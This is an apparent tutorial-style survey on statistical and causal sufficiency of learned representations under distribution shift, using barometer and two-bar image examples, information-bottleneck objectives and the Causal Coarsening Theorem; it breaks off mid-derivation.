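# Statistical and causal sufficiency of learned representations under distribution shift

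## Background: representations, interventions and shifts in the data

Machine-learning models usually turn the input into a representation, a compressed description that keeps some features and drops others, and then predict from the representation alone. Training favours features that help predict the target in the training data. Those features may not be sufficient when someone intervenes on the input, or when the data come from another hospital or year.

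A falling barometer needle predicts rain but does not cause it. Atmospheric pressure is a common cause of the reading and the storm (Woodward, 2007), so pushing the needle down would not bring rain. Holding it up would not prevent rain either, because once the pressure had dropped, the rain would have come with or without the barometer's fall (Papineau, 1978). A model that keeps only the needle reading can forecast quite well until someone tampers with the needle.

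Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, use the same barometer example and add that seeing a low reading may well cause a person to pack an umbrella. The needle is then a cause of umbrella-packing but only a sign of the weather, so whether a feature is causal depends on the target.

A representation can therefore be sufficient in two senses. It is statistically sufficient if it keeps all the information the input has about the target under one distribution. It is causally sufficient if it keeps every difference between inputs that changes the target when someone intervenes to set the input. Comparing the two requires terms from information theory and causal modeling.

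### Encoder, representation and head

A model predicts a target Y from an input X. Its first part, the encoder φ, computes the representation Z = φ(X), and its last part, the head f, turns Z into the prediction f(Z). *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for predictors. In an image classifier, X might be a million pixel values, Z a few hundred numbers, and f a single layer of weights.

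Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and adjusts φ and f to minimise the average loss, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. This procedure uses no causal information, so if the needle reading lowers the loss, training pushes the encoder to keep it.

### Information in bits

"Keeping information" needs a unit, and Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied the standard one. He measured the uncertainty about a variable by its entropy:

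H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81 bits. In *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, Timme and Lapish (2018) suggest reading bits as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value.

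The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Shannon showed that it never exceeds H(Y), and equals it only when X and Y are independent. The difference is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Timme and Lapish give an example with two linked coins. Each coin alone looks fair, but the second matches the first 80% of the time. Knowing the first coin's result reduces the uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so the first coin carries about 0.28 bits of information about the second.

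The conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z), measures how much information X adds about Y once Z is known. This makes it a natural measure of the information about Y that an encoder discards. Because the encoder computes Z from X, Z can contain at most as much information about Y as X does.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses an online shop to illustrate that mutual information is symmetric. Learning that a customer has bought a laptop reduces uncertainty about whether she has bought a laptop rucksack by exactly as much as learning about the rucksack reduces uncertainty about the laptop. Recommending a rucksack to someone buying a laptop makes sense, but recommending a laptop to someone looking for a rucksack is rather silly. A recommendation is an action, and mutual information does not determine the effect of an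 action.

### Causal models and interventions

Structural causal models put the direction back. Such a model has one assignment for each variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is a noise term independent of the other noise terms. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. For the barometer, pressure A has no parents in the model, the needle B depends on A plus noise, and the weather W depends on A plus other noise. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per mechanism:

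P(a, b, w) = P(a) P(b | a) P(w | a)

An intervention do(B=b) deletes the assignment for B and puts the constant b in its place, which cuts B off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. It need not be anyone's deliberate act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, so a jolt that jams the needle would count. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state the general rule for computing the result, the truncated factorisation: drop the factors of the variables that the intervention sets, and keep the rest. Here P(b | a) goes. Summing over pressure gives two different quantities:

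P(w | b) = Σₐ P(w | a) P(a | b)

P(w | do(b)) = Σₐ P(w | a) P(a)

The two formulas differ only in the weights. We revise the probability of low pressure when we see a low needle, but we learn nothing about the pressure by pushing the needle down. Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of days, the probability of rain is 0.8 under low pressure and 0.1 under high pressure, and the needle agrees with the pressure 90% of the time. The probability of rain on an ordinary day is then 31%. It rises to 66% if we observe a low reading, but stays at 31% if we force the needle down.

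If the data contain needle readings and weather but not the pressure A, then A is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the input and the target. Hidden confounders make causal questions hard to answer from observational data alone. Schölkopf and colleagues cite the finding that stork numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. All three models can produce the same distributions over storks and births, so no amount of such data can distinguish them without further assumptions.

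### Environments, and shifts as interventions

An environment is one source of data with its own distribution. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the environments are American states, each with its own eligibility rules for food stamps, and a model predicts from household attributes whether a family receives them. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is used on.

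Schölkopf and colleagues connect shifts to causal models. If the joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, any change in it must come from a change in at least one mechanism. They add a less certain but useful hypothesis that small shifts usually change only a few mechanisms at a time. In their example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, so P(altitude) changes between the countries. The physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) stays about the same. If we instead factor the joint distribution into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), both factors change between the countries.

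A shift is an intervention on some part of the model. It is usually a soft intervention, which replaces one mechanism with another instead of fixing the variable at a constant. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, prove that if a variable has finitely many values, some random remapping of those values turns any conditional distribution of the variable, given its parents, into any other. The data do not determine which remapping took place. If a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four, someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Richens and Everitt name changes that are not naturally described as interventions, such as a biased selection of cases or a change in which variables exist.

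A model's user can observe the joint distribution of input and target, which describes the data more coarsely than the mechanisms do. It factors as P(X) P(Y | X), and either factor can change. In a covariate shift, only P(X) changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained on sunny days and then used in snow, where the weather differs but what makes something a car does not. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when patients develop resistance to a drug and the same dose has less effect. Concept shift is harder to correct. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting the data or aligning the representations can often partly correct for a change in P(X), but when P(Y | X) changes, the learned mapping no longer holds and conventional adaptation methods offer no guarantees.

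It is tempting to read a change in P(Y | X) as a change in how Y comes about. With a hidden confounder at work that reading may be right or wrong, and P(X) and P(Y | X) alone do not settle which. The invented barometer figures include both cases:

| What changes | P(needle low) | P(rain given needle low) | P(rain given do(needle low)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training data) | 34% | 66% | 31% |
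| Rain follows low pressure with probability 0.5, not 0.8 | 34% | 42% | 22% |
| Pressure is low on 60% of days, not 30% | 58% | 75% | 52% |
| Faulty needles point low at random on 34% of days | 34% | 31% | 31% |

The mechanism of rain changes only in the second row. In the last row, the weather and the frequency of low readings are unchanged, but the forecaster's rule no longer works because the shift broke the link between the needle and pressure. The needle carried about 0.2 bits of information about rain in the training data and carries none after the shift. A feature's mutual information with the target depends on the distribution, so a shift can remove it without changing the target.

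The third row is a shift in the confounder. Barboza and colleagues describe the same pattern with a treatment that doctors give mostly to severe cases. If severe cases become more common, the observed association between treatment and recovery can change, and so can the average effect of treating everyone. The effect at each level of severity, P(y | do(x), c), stays fixed. Likewise, the chance of rain at a given pressure is the same in the first and third rows, but only someone who records the pressure, and not just the needle's position, can use this fact.

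Reddy and colleagues sort the cases by what an unobserved variable U influences. If U influences only X, and X causes Y, then P(Y | X) stays the same when U shifts. If U influences only Y, and Y causes X, then P(X | Y) stays the same. If U influences both, every distribution over X and Y alone may change. P(X, Y | U) remains stable, but it is unavailable because U is unobserved. According to *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), if there are no unobserved confounders, a change in a variable's distribution given its direct causes amounts to a new equation for that variable. This does not apply to the distribution of rain given the needle, because the needle is not a direct cause of rain.

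Comparing P(Y | X) between two environments also requires the inputs to occur in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when they do not. For example, a hospital that has never scanned children has no data on their outcomes to compare with another hospital's.

### An example with two bars

Chalupka and colleagues built a small example in which the causal and the merely predictive parts of an input are both visible. An adapted version runs as follows. Two hidden fair coins, H1 and H2, generate a black-and-white image X. The image contains a vertical bar (S=1) exactly when H1=1, and a horizontal bar (C=1) exactly when H2=1. A vertical bar is a full column of black pixels and a horizontal bar a full row; their positions are random. The target Y takes the value 1 with probability

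P(Y=1 | C, H1) = 0.1 + 0.3C + 0.5H1

In Chalupka and colleagues' original setup, the target is a behaviour that follows the image, such as the response of a person or a neuron. The coefficients here are illustrative and do not come from their work.

S does not appear in the formula. In the recorded images a vertical bar always accompanies H1=1, so it predicts Y, but painting a vertical bar into an image leaves H1 as it was, and Y does not respond. The vertical bar is a spurious feature, the counterpart of the barometer needle, and H1 is the hidden confounder behind it. Painting in a horizontal bar changes C, and that does change the probability of Y. Chalupka and colleagues define such a manipulation as a change to the pixels that affects no other variable, which gives

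P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σₕ P(Y | X=x, H1=h) P(H1=h)

with the coin at its ordinary odds whatever the picture now contains.

Suppose an encoder and a head are trained on many of these images and their outcomes, and none of the images has a painted bar. The encoder may keep both bars while the head uses only the vertical one, and inspecting either component would not reveal which bar to paint to change Y. That leaves three questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. Does Z contain the information about the horizontal bar? Can we tell from the data that the horizontal bar, not the vertical one, is the cause? Does the model use the horizontal bar to compute its output?

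## Two definitions of a sufficient representation

An encoder that reduces a picture to "horizontal bar or no horizontal bar" discards the vertical bar, the positions of both bars and the noise in all the other pixels. How much this loss matters depends on whether the representation is meant to forecast Y or to choose what to paint. The definition of sufficiency for forecasting is older and comes from statistics.

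### From Fisher's statistic to prediction

The statistician R. A. Fisher studied how to estimate an unknown parameter from data. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate θ, its probability of landing heads. Any particular sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1−θ)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, which does not depend on the order of the tosses. Once we know k, all orders are equally likely whatever θ is, so the order contains no further information about θ. The number of heads is therefore a sufficient statistic for θ. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) states the general condition for sufficiency, which is that the statistic has as much mutual information with θ as the full data have.

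Prediction puts the target Y in the place of the parameter. In the definition that *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) uses, a representation Z is sufficient for Y if and only if

I(X;Y | Z) = 0

If Z is sufficient, someone who has Z would not predict Y any better by also having X. Because the encoder computes Z from X, I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y | Z), and the second term is zero exactly when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) includes a proof of this equivalence. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, gives a third version, which requires P(Y | X=x) to depend on x only through φ(x). An encoder may therefore merge two inputs only if they have the same P(Y | X=x).

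Good accuracy does not show that a representation is sufficient. In the bar images, the probability of Y=1 is 0.1 with no bars, 0.4 with only a horizontal bar, 0.6 with only a vertical bar and 0.9 with both. The best yes-or-no guess is "yes" exactly when there is a vertical bar, which is right 75% of the time. Knowing whether there is also a horizontal bar never changes the guess, so an encoder that keeps only the vertical bar allows the same accuracy. But that encoder is not sufficient, because it gives the same output for images with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and likewise for 0.6 and 0.9. It loses about 0.09 of the 0.28 bits that the image contains about Y.

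### The smallest sufficient representation

If Z is a copy of X, it is trivially sufficient because nothing is lost. This is a problem for tests of sufficiency in practice. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) discusses a test of whether a network represents probabilities. Experimenters train a network to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy cues, freeze it, and feed its internal representation into a second network that also receives a third cue. If the combined system uses all three cues optimally, the frozen representation must have kept what was needed. But a "copycat" network that only passes its inputs along would do equally well, so the paper calls for a test of minimality too.

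A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes the same property in terms of partitions, where a minimal sufficient representation induces the coarsest partition of the inputs that is still sufficient.

For prediction, the minimal sufficient representation is the posterior, which maps each input x to the distribution P(Y | X=x). It is sufficient because it contains the best prediction for every input. It is minimal because any sufficient Z satisfies P(Y | X=x) = P(Y | Z=φ(x)), so the posterior is a function of Z. Armstrong notes that this holds in general, except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

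Chalupka and colleagues group inputs that have the same posterior, P(Y | X=x), and call this grouping the observational partition. The minimal sufficient representation is therefore the same as the observational partition, apart from the names of the groups. The bar images have four observational classes, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Each class contains a quarter of the images, and a two-bit label is enough to record the class. Chalupka and colleagues prove that no variable with the same predictive content has lower entropy than such a label.

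### Sufficient under which distribution?

Under Fisher's definition, the count of heads is sufficient whatever the coin's bias. The predictive definition refers to only one joint distribution of X and Y, so a change in that distribution can make a sufficient representation insufficient, or the reverse, even if the encoder stays the same.

If the two hidden coins behind the bar images happened to land alike throughout the training data, every image would have both bars or neither, and an encoder that kept only the vertical bar would be sufficient. Once the coins no longer always landed alike, the same encoder would lose the 0.09 bits mentioned above. An encoder that keeps only the horizontal bar can change in the opposite direction. It loses 0.21 bits in the original data, but becomes sufficient if someone replaces the natural vertical bars with bars stamped on at random, because vertical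 bars then no longer predict anything.

Sufficiency depends on the target as much as on the distribution, so it makes little sense to call a representation sufficient without naming both. Armstrong describes sufficiency as a joint property of the summary and the named task variable, to be checked separately for each task. A summary of a chest X-ray that is sufficient for diagnosing pneumonia may well be useless for detecting broken ribs.

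### The information bottleneck

Exact sufficiency is often too much to ask. Real photographs rarely have exactly the same posterior, so an encoder that merges only exact ties may merge hardly anything. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed a compromise in 1999, the information bottleneck. It chooses the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the information that Z retains about the input, which the method tries to minimize, and the second is the information that Z retains about the target. The number β sets their relative weight. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) describes the method as trading one bit of complexity for 1/β bits of predictive information. If β = 10, removing one bit of complexity improves the objective only when it loses less than 0.1 bits of predictive information. Starting from the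 four-class representation of the bar images, dropping the horizontal bar removes 1 bit and loses 0.09 bits of predictive information, so it improves the objective. Dropping the vertical bar also removes 1 bit but loses 0.21 bits, so it makes the objective worse. The objective depends only on these amounts of information and does not refer to causes.

As β goes to infinity, prediction takes priority over compression, and Shalizi and Crutchfield conclude that the solution should be the observational partition, though it is not obvious to them whether the usual iterative algorithm still works in that limit. Continuous inputs are also a problem because, according to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), the theorem connecting the objective to minimal sufficient statistics holds in only one direction for continuous X. Minimising the objective in that case has no formal connection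 to finding those statistics.

Armstrong has worked out how sufficiency relates to the bottleneck. Some encoders give different outputs for inputs with the same posterior, for instance by recording where in the picture the bars are. Averaging such an encoder's outputs over each group of inputs with equal posteriors leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged and lowers I(X;Z) by exactly the number of bits the encoder used to record differences within the groups. The best achievable trade-off at every β is therefore the same whether the encoder starts from the raw image or from the four-class label.

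Armstrong's result also covers targets that the input determines completely, such as unambiguous labels. For these targets, the best encoder switches from outputting a constant to outputting the full label as β rises past 1, with no gradual trade-off. All of this requires exact sufficiency, and Armstrong warns that the equalities do not follow if a representation is only approximately sufficient.

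### The causal partition

For interventions, Chalupka and colleagues keep the construction and change the probability. Two inputs belong to the same causal class if

P(Y | do(X=x)) = P(Y | do(X=x′))

The classes form the causal partition. A representation φ is causally sufficient if it assigns different values to inputs from different causal classes, so that P(Y | do(X=x)) depends on x only through φ(x). The causal partition is the minimal causally sufficient representation, just as the observational partition is the minimal statistically sufficient one.

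For the bar images, the formula for an intervention averages over the hidden coin H1. The probability of Y=1 is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.35 without a horizontal bar and ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.65 with one. Vertical bars don't change either probability.

| Image | P(Y=1) when the image occurs naturally | P(Y=1) when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
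| Vertical bar only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The four observational classes collapse into two causal ones, and the order changes too. Y=1 is more likely given an image with only a vertical bar than given one with only a horizontal bar (0.6 against 0.4), but painting the horizontal bar makes Y=1 more likely (0.65 against 0.35).

### Control in bits

The causal partition separates any two inputs whose effects differ at all, however slightly. To trade causal content against compression, as the bottleneck does for predictive content, one needs a causal quantity to put in the place of mutual information. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, defined one. Someone first has to say how often each intervention will happen, which they call an intervention protocol, a distribution p*(x) that is independent of everything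 else in the system. The causal entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after these interventions:

H_c(Y | do(X)) = Σₓ p*(x) H(Y | do(X=x))

The causal information gain is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

I_c(Y | do(X)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y | do(X))

In their example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the temperature and on advertising, and the number of people wearing shorts also depends on the temperature. The number of people wearing shorts has about 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, and advertising has 0.41, so anyone who ranked the two by mutual information would try to raise sales by changing what people wear. Setting the number of people wearing shorts does not change the distribution of sales, so its causal information gain is zero. The gain for advertising is 0.41 bits, the same as its mutual information, because nothing confounds advertising with sales.

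*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) shows that causal information gain, unlike mutual information, can be negative, because an intervention can leave the target more uncertain than it was. For example, suppose half of all days are cold, and a thermostat turns the heating on exactly on those days, so the room is always comfortable and comfort has zero entropy. If someone jams the heating on or off, the room is comfortable only half of the time. The entropy of comfort rises to 1 bit, so the gain is −1 bit.

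The gain can also be zero when there is an effect, as Simoes and colleagues point out, because two different distributions may have the same entropy. If the bar images never naturally contained a horizontal bar, Y=1 would have a probability of 0.35, and painting one in would raise that to 0.65. A 35% chance and a 65% chance are equally uncertain, so the gain would be zero. The gain measures how much more predictable an intervention makes the target, which is not always the same as how much it changes the target.

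### Setting a representation to a value

The formulas so far are about setting X. For a representation we need I_c(Y | do(Z)), but the meaning of do(Z=z) is not obvious. Z is a function of the input, so we can set it only by changing the input, and many inputs usually have the same Z. "Set the vertical-bar feature to 1" could mean choosing any image with a vertical bar, with or without a horizontal one.

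Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, resolve this with a prior p*(x), a distribution over the inputs that the person intervening might choose. Write q(z | x) for the probability that the encoder outputs z when the input is x. For a deterministic encoder this is simply 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of each input that could realise z, and the effect of setting Z is the weighted average of the effects of those inputs:

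p*(x | z) = q(z | x) p*(x) / Σₓ′ q(z | x′) p*(x′)

P(y | do(Z=z)) = Σₓ p*(x | z) P(y | do(X=x))

In practice they make p* uniform. They concede that it may look odd to settle by convention what an intervention does. If someone warms a gas, for example, the effect on the speeds of its particles could depend on the type of radiator, and that is a fact about the world. They answer that Z is an artificial summary of X, not a pre-existing variable with its own way of acting on X, so whoever builds Z can also define how setting it translates into inputs, provided they do so consistently.

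The choice of prior affects the result. Suppose an encoder keeps only the vertical bar, and the prior makes all four kinds of image equally likely. Setting the representation to "vertical bar" then produces a horizontal bar half of the time, and so does setting it to "no vertical bar". The probability of Y=1 is 0.5 either way, so the representation gives no control over Y. Now suppose the person intervening tends to paint the two bars together, so that 90% of the chosen images with a vertical bar also have a horizontal one, against 10% of those without. Setting the representation now moves the probability of Y=1 between 0.38 and 0.62, and the causal information gain is 0.04 bits. This gain comes from the horizontal bar, which usually appears with the vertical one, and the vertical bar itself still has no effect on Y.

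Chalupka and colleagues avoid this by defining an intervention on one feature as a change to the image that leaves the other relevant features alone. Intervening on the vertical bar then means adding or removing it while leaving the horizontal bar as it was. By that definition, vertical bars have no effect in any image. Chalupka and colleagues accept that such a change is sometimes impossible, since features of an image can share pixels, as average brightness and the presence of a shape do.

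Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, give a third definition, which holds the causes of the image fixed and draws from the images that those causes would naturally produce with the desired feature. This works for adding grass to a photograph of a dog. It would fail for the vertical bar, since there are no images to draw from: an image with a vertical bar never occurs naturally when H1=0.

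The choice of prior does not affect whether a representation is causally sufficient. If it is, all inputs that share a value of Z have the same effect on Y, and a weighted average of identical distributions does not depend on the weights. The prior matters only for measuring how far other representations fall short.

### Interventional D-sufficiency

With do(Z) defined, Simoes and colleagues call a representation interventionally D-sufficient for Y if

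I_c(Y | do(Z)) = D

D is an amount of control, and one may ask for as much or as little as one likes. Among the representations that provide the chosen amount, the optimal one has the smallest I(X;Z). To find it they minimise a causal version of the bottleneck objective:

I(X;Z) − β I_c(Y | do(Z))

The first term still measures compression under the natural distribution of inputs. The second now depends on the interventional distributions and the prior, so evaluating it requires knowing the effects of interventions or being able to compute them from the available data. Simoes and colleagues also tried both objectives on small simulated systems, and the ordinary bottleneck missed the causal structure whenever there was confounding.

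D-sufficiency and the causal partition meet at the maximum. Entropy is strictly concave, which means that a mixture of different distributions is always more uncertain than those distributions are on average. Merging two inputs with different effects therefore always costs some control, even when the two effects have the same entropy. Mixing a 35% chance with a 65% chance in equal parts gives a 50% chance, and the uncertainty goes up from 0.93 bits to 1 bit. Merging inputs with identical effects costs nothing. It follows that, as long as the prior gives every input some weight, a representation is causally sufficient exactly when

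I_c(Y | do(Z)) = I_c(Y | do(X))

This is the counterpart of I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Simoes and colleagues use the concavity argument to prove that if Z has exactly as many values as there are causal classes, the representation with the most control is the causal partition.

Values of D below the maximum are harder to interpret, and the uniform prior can make them misleading. Suppose the bar images are 10 by 10 pixels. If every black-and-white image is equally likely, only about 1% contain a complete black row. Consider an encoder that outputs the same constant for every image. Setting the representation to that constant means drawing an image at random. Such an image almost never has a horizontal bar, so the probability of Y=1 is about 0.35. The causal information gain is 0.063 bits out of a maximum of 0.066, so the representation appears to provide 96% of the available control, although it cannot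 be used to control anything.

This is because H(Y) is computed from the natural data, where half of the images have a horizontal bar, while the causal entropy is computed from the prior, where almost none do. This difference causes most of the drop in uncertainty. Comparisons between representations remain valid because H(Y) is the same for all of them, but a gain is hard to interpret without knowing the gain of a constant representation under the same prior.

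### Both definitions on the bar images

The table below applies both definitions to five encoders. The prior over the interventions makes the four kinds of image equally likely, so a constant encoder scores zero.

| The encoder keeps | I(Z;Y) in bits | I_c(Y given do(Z)) in bits | Statistically sufficient | Causally sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| The vertical bar | 0.19 | 0 | No | No |
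| The horizontal bar | 0.07 | 0.07 | No | Yes |
| Both bars | 0.28 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| The whole image | 0.28 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

The horizontal bar contains less than a quarter of the information about Y, but it is the only bar that controls Y. An engineer who could keep only one bar and chose it by mutual information alone would discard the horizontal one.

The whole image is sufficient in both senses for any target, any distribution and any set of interventions, because it preserves every distinction between inputs. The same is true of the output of any encoder that allows the input to be reconstructed exactly. Whether a representation is sufficient is therefore an interesting question only when the encoder has to discard something. A large network that preserves nearly all of its input may pass both tests even if its predictions depend entirely on the vertical bar.

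If all four kinds of image occur in the data, every statistically sufficient encoder of them is also causally sufficient. Chalupka and colleagues proved that statistical sufficiency usually implies causal sufficiency, though there are exceptions.

### Sufficient for which interventions?

Statistical sufficiency is relative to a distribution, and causal sufficiency is relative to a set of interventions. The definition above covers every intervention that sets the whole input, do(X=x) for all x. If the only available intervention is a stamp that adds vertical bars, a representation has no differences between effects to preserve, so a constant representation is sufficient.

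A representation must meet a stricter requirement when the set of interventions is wider. In the training data where the two coins always land alike, an encoder can keep either the vertical or the horizontal bar and be statistically sufficient. Painting a single bar creates an image that never occurred in those data, and only the encoder that kept the horizontal bar will then distinguish the images it needs to.

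The causal partition also depends on how often the hidden confounder takes each value, because P(Y | do(X=x)) averages over those values. Suppose the images also vary in colour, and red raises the probability of Y=1 by 0.2 when H1=1 and lowers it by 0.2 when H1=0. With a fair coin the two effects cancel, so red and black images belong to the same causal class and a causally sufficient encoder may ignore colour. If the coin changes so that H1=1 with probability 0.8, red raises the probability of Y=1 by 0.12 on average, and an encoder that ignores colour is no longer causally sufficient. Preventing this would take a stronger definition that required equal effects at every value of H1.

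Causal sufficiency can also be far too weak for prediction when Y causes X. For example, measles causes a rash, but painting spots on a patient or covering them up does not change whether she has measles. Setting X has no effect on Y, so a constant representation is causally sufficient but useless for diagnosis. Chalupka and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the target comes after the image. An agent that acts repeatedly, where each action changes the next input, needs a notion of sufficiency for control that a single do(X=x) does not provide.

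### Other meanings of the same words

Three other ideas have confusingly similar names. One is the "causal sufficiency" of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, a common term in work on discovering causal graphs from data. They call a set of variables causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of its members, meaning there are no hidden confounders. This is a property of the measured variables and doesn't require an encoder. In the bar-image example, X and Y are not causally sufficient in this sense because H1 is missing, but the horizontal-bar representation still keeps every causal difference between images.

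The two definitions of a sufficient representation agree if nothing confounds X and Y and X comes before Y. P(Y | do(X=x)) then equals P(Y | X=x), so the two partitions are the same. Wang and Jordan assume these conditions hold for images that human annotators have labelled by looking at them, because the label then depends only on the picture. For the same reason, Chalupka and colleagues regard standard image datasets, such as the MNIST handwritten digits, as causal data already.

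#### Sufficient causes

In everyday speech a sufficient cause is one that is enough to bring about its effect. Judea Pearl turned this into a probability, and Wang and Jordan use it to score representations. Write Y(Z=z) for the label that an input would have received if its representation had been z. For an input with representation z and label y, the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y(Z=z) = y | Z≠z, Y≠y)

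The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a feature would produce the label in cases that have neither. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes annotators label it "dog", so the face scores high. Adding grass does not, even if dogs and grass often appear together. Wang and Jordan call a representation non-spurious if this probability is high.

The probability of necessity runs the other way:

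PN = P(Y(Z≠z) ≠ y | Z=z, Y=y)

It is the chance that removing the feature would remove the label. The feature "a dog's face and four legs" scores low, because removing one leg breaks the feature and leaves a dog. Wang and Jordan call a representation efficient if this probability is high. A combined score, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, requires the label to respond in both directions:

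PNS = P(Y(Z≠z) ≠ y, Y(Z=z) = y)

The score for a whole dataset is the product of the scores of its individual data points. Each dimension of a representation also gets its own score, computed with the other dimensions held fixed, because a representation can score well as a whole and still contain unnecessary dimensions. If one dimension is the true cause and another is a slightly noisy copy of it, the pair scores well, but the copy scores badly once the original is held fixed.

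These are counterfactual quantities, about what would have happened to the very same case, and even a perfect experiment does not generally determine them. Wang and Jordan therefore work with a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(Y=y | do(Z=z)) − P(Y=y | do(Z≠z))

The two sides are equal if the feature never prevents the outcome. For the horizontal bar and the outcome Y=1, the bound is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. This is not very high because the bar's effect is not strong enough to determine the outcome, even though the bar is causally sufficient in the sense of keeping every difference that matters.

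A representation can also have a high probability of sufficiency without being causally sufficient. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or if someone presses a button. A representation that keeps only the smoke has a probability of sufficiency of 1 for the alarm, since adding smoke always sets it off. But it is not causally sufficient, because it merges "button pressed" with "button not pressed", which have different effects when there is no smoke. The two definitions disagree here because causal sufficiency requires a representation to keep everything that affects the label, while Wang and Jordan's scores measure how decisively a feature produces the label.

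#### Causal states

The most misleading name is "causal state", which comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and use information about their past. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) restates the theory's central definition, that two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same prediction for the future. *Computational Mechanics* proves that these states are minimal sufficient statistics for predicting the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that when the output depends only on the current input, two inputs x and x′ are in the same causal state if and only if P(Y | X=x) = P(Y | X=x′).

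That is the observational partition, and its definition involves no interventions. The bar images have four causal states but two causal classes. Different readings of a barometer needle are different causal states for the weather because they lead to different forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield found that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had developed essentially the same construction in the 1970s while trying to explain what causation is. They recommend causal states to anyone who wants to represent the causal structure of a natural process. When there is a hidden confounder, though, causal states separate inputs that differ only in what they reveal about the confounder.

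Chalupka and colleagues started from computational mechanics but allowed for hidden common causes. They therefore had to distinguish P(Y | X=x) from P(Y | do(X=x)), and defined two partitions where computational mechanics has one.

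## What an exactly sufficient representation preserves

In the bar images, each of the four observational classes lies inside one of the two causal classes. Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, observational classes are almost always nested in causal classes this way, although two partitions of the same inputs need not be nested in general.

### The theorem and its assumptions

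The theorem is about an input X, a target Y and a hidden variable H that may influence both. Their joint distribution has the form

P(h, x, y) = P(h) P(x | h) P(y | x, h)

H can stand for several hidden variables. All the variables are discrete, with finitely many values. The input X can cause the target Y, but not the reverse. Chalupka and colleagues ensure this by assuming that Y takes its value after X and that X contains no trace of Y. Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* lists these conditions along with an important technical condition on the confounding.

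For almost all distributions of this form,

if P(Y | X=x) = P(Y | X=x′), then P(Y | do(X=x)) = P(Y | do(X=x′)).

The causal partition is then a coarsening of the observational one, obtained by merging some of its classes. A statistically sufficient encoder merges only inputs with the same prediction. If those inputs also have the same effect, the encoder is causally sufficient too. This holds even for the minimal sufficient representation, which merges as much as sufficiency permits.

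The theorem guarantees that a sufficient representation preserves the distinctions needed to assign each image its effect, but the observational data do not supply the values of those effects. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of an image that is either all black or all white, with a hidden confounder. Black and white images lead to different predictions and have different effects, so the observational and causal partitions are identical, yet P(Y | X=black) generally differs from P(Y | do(X=black)).

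### Why violations are rare

Suppose two inputs x and x′ have different effects but the same prediction. Written out in terms of the model's parameters, the prediction for x is

P(Y=1 | x) = Σₕ P(h) P(x | h) P(Y=1 | x, h) / Σₕ P(h) P(x | h)

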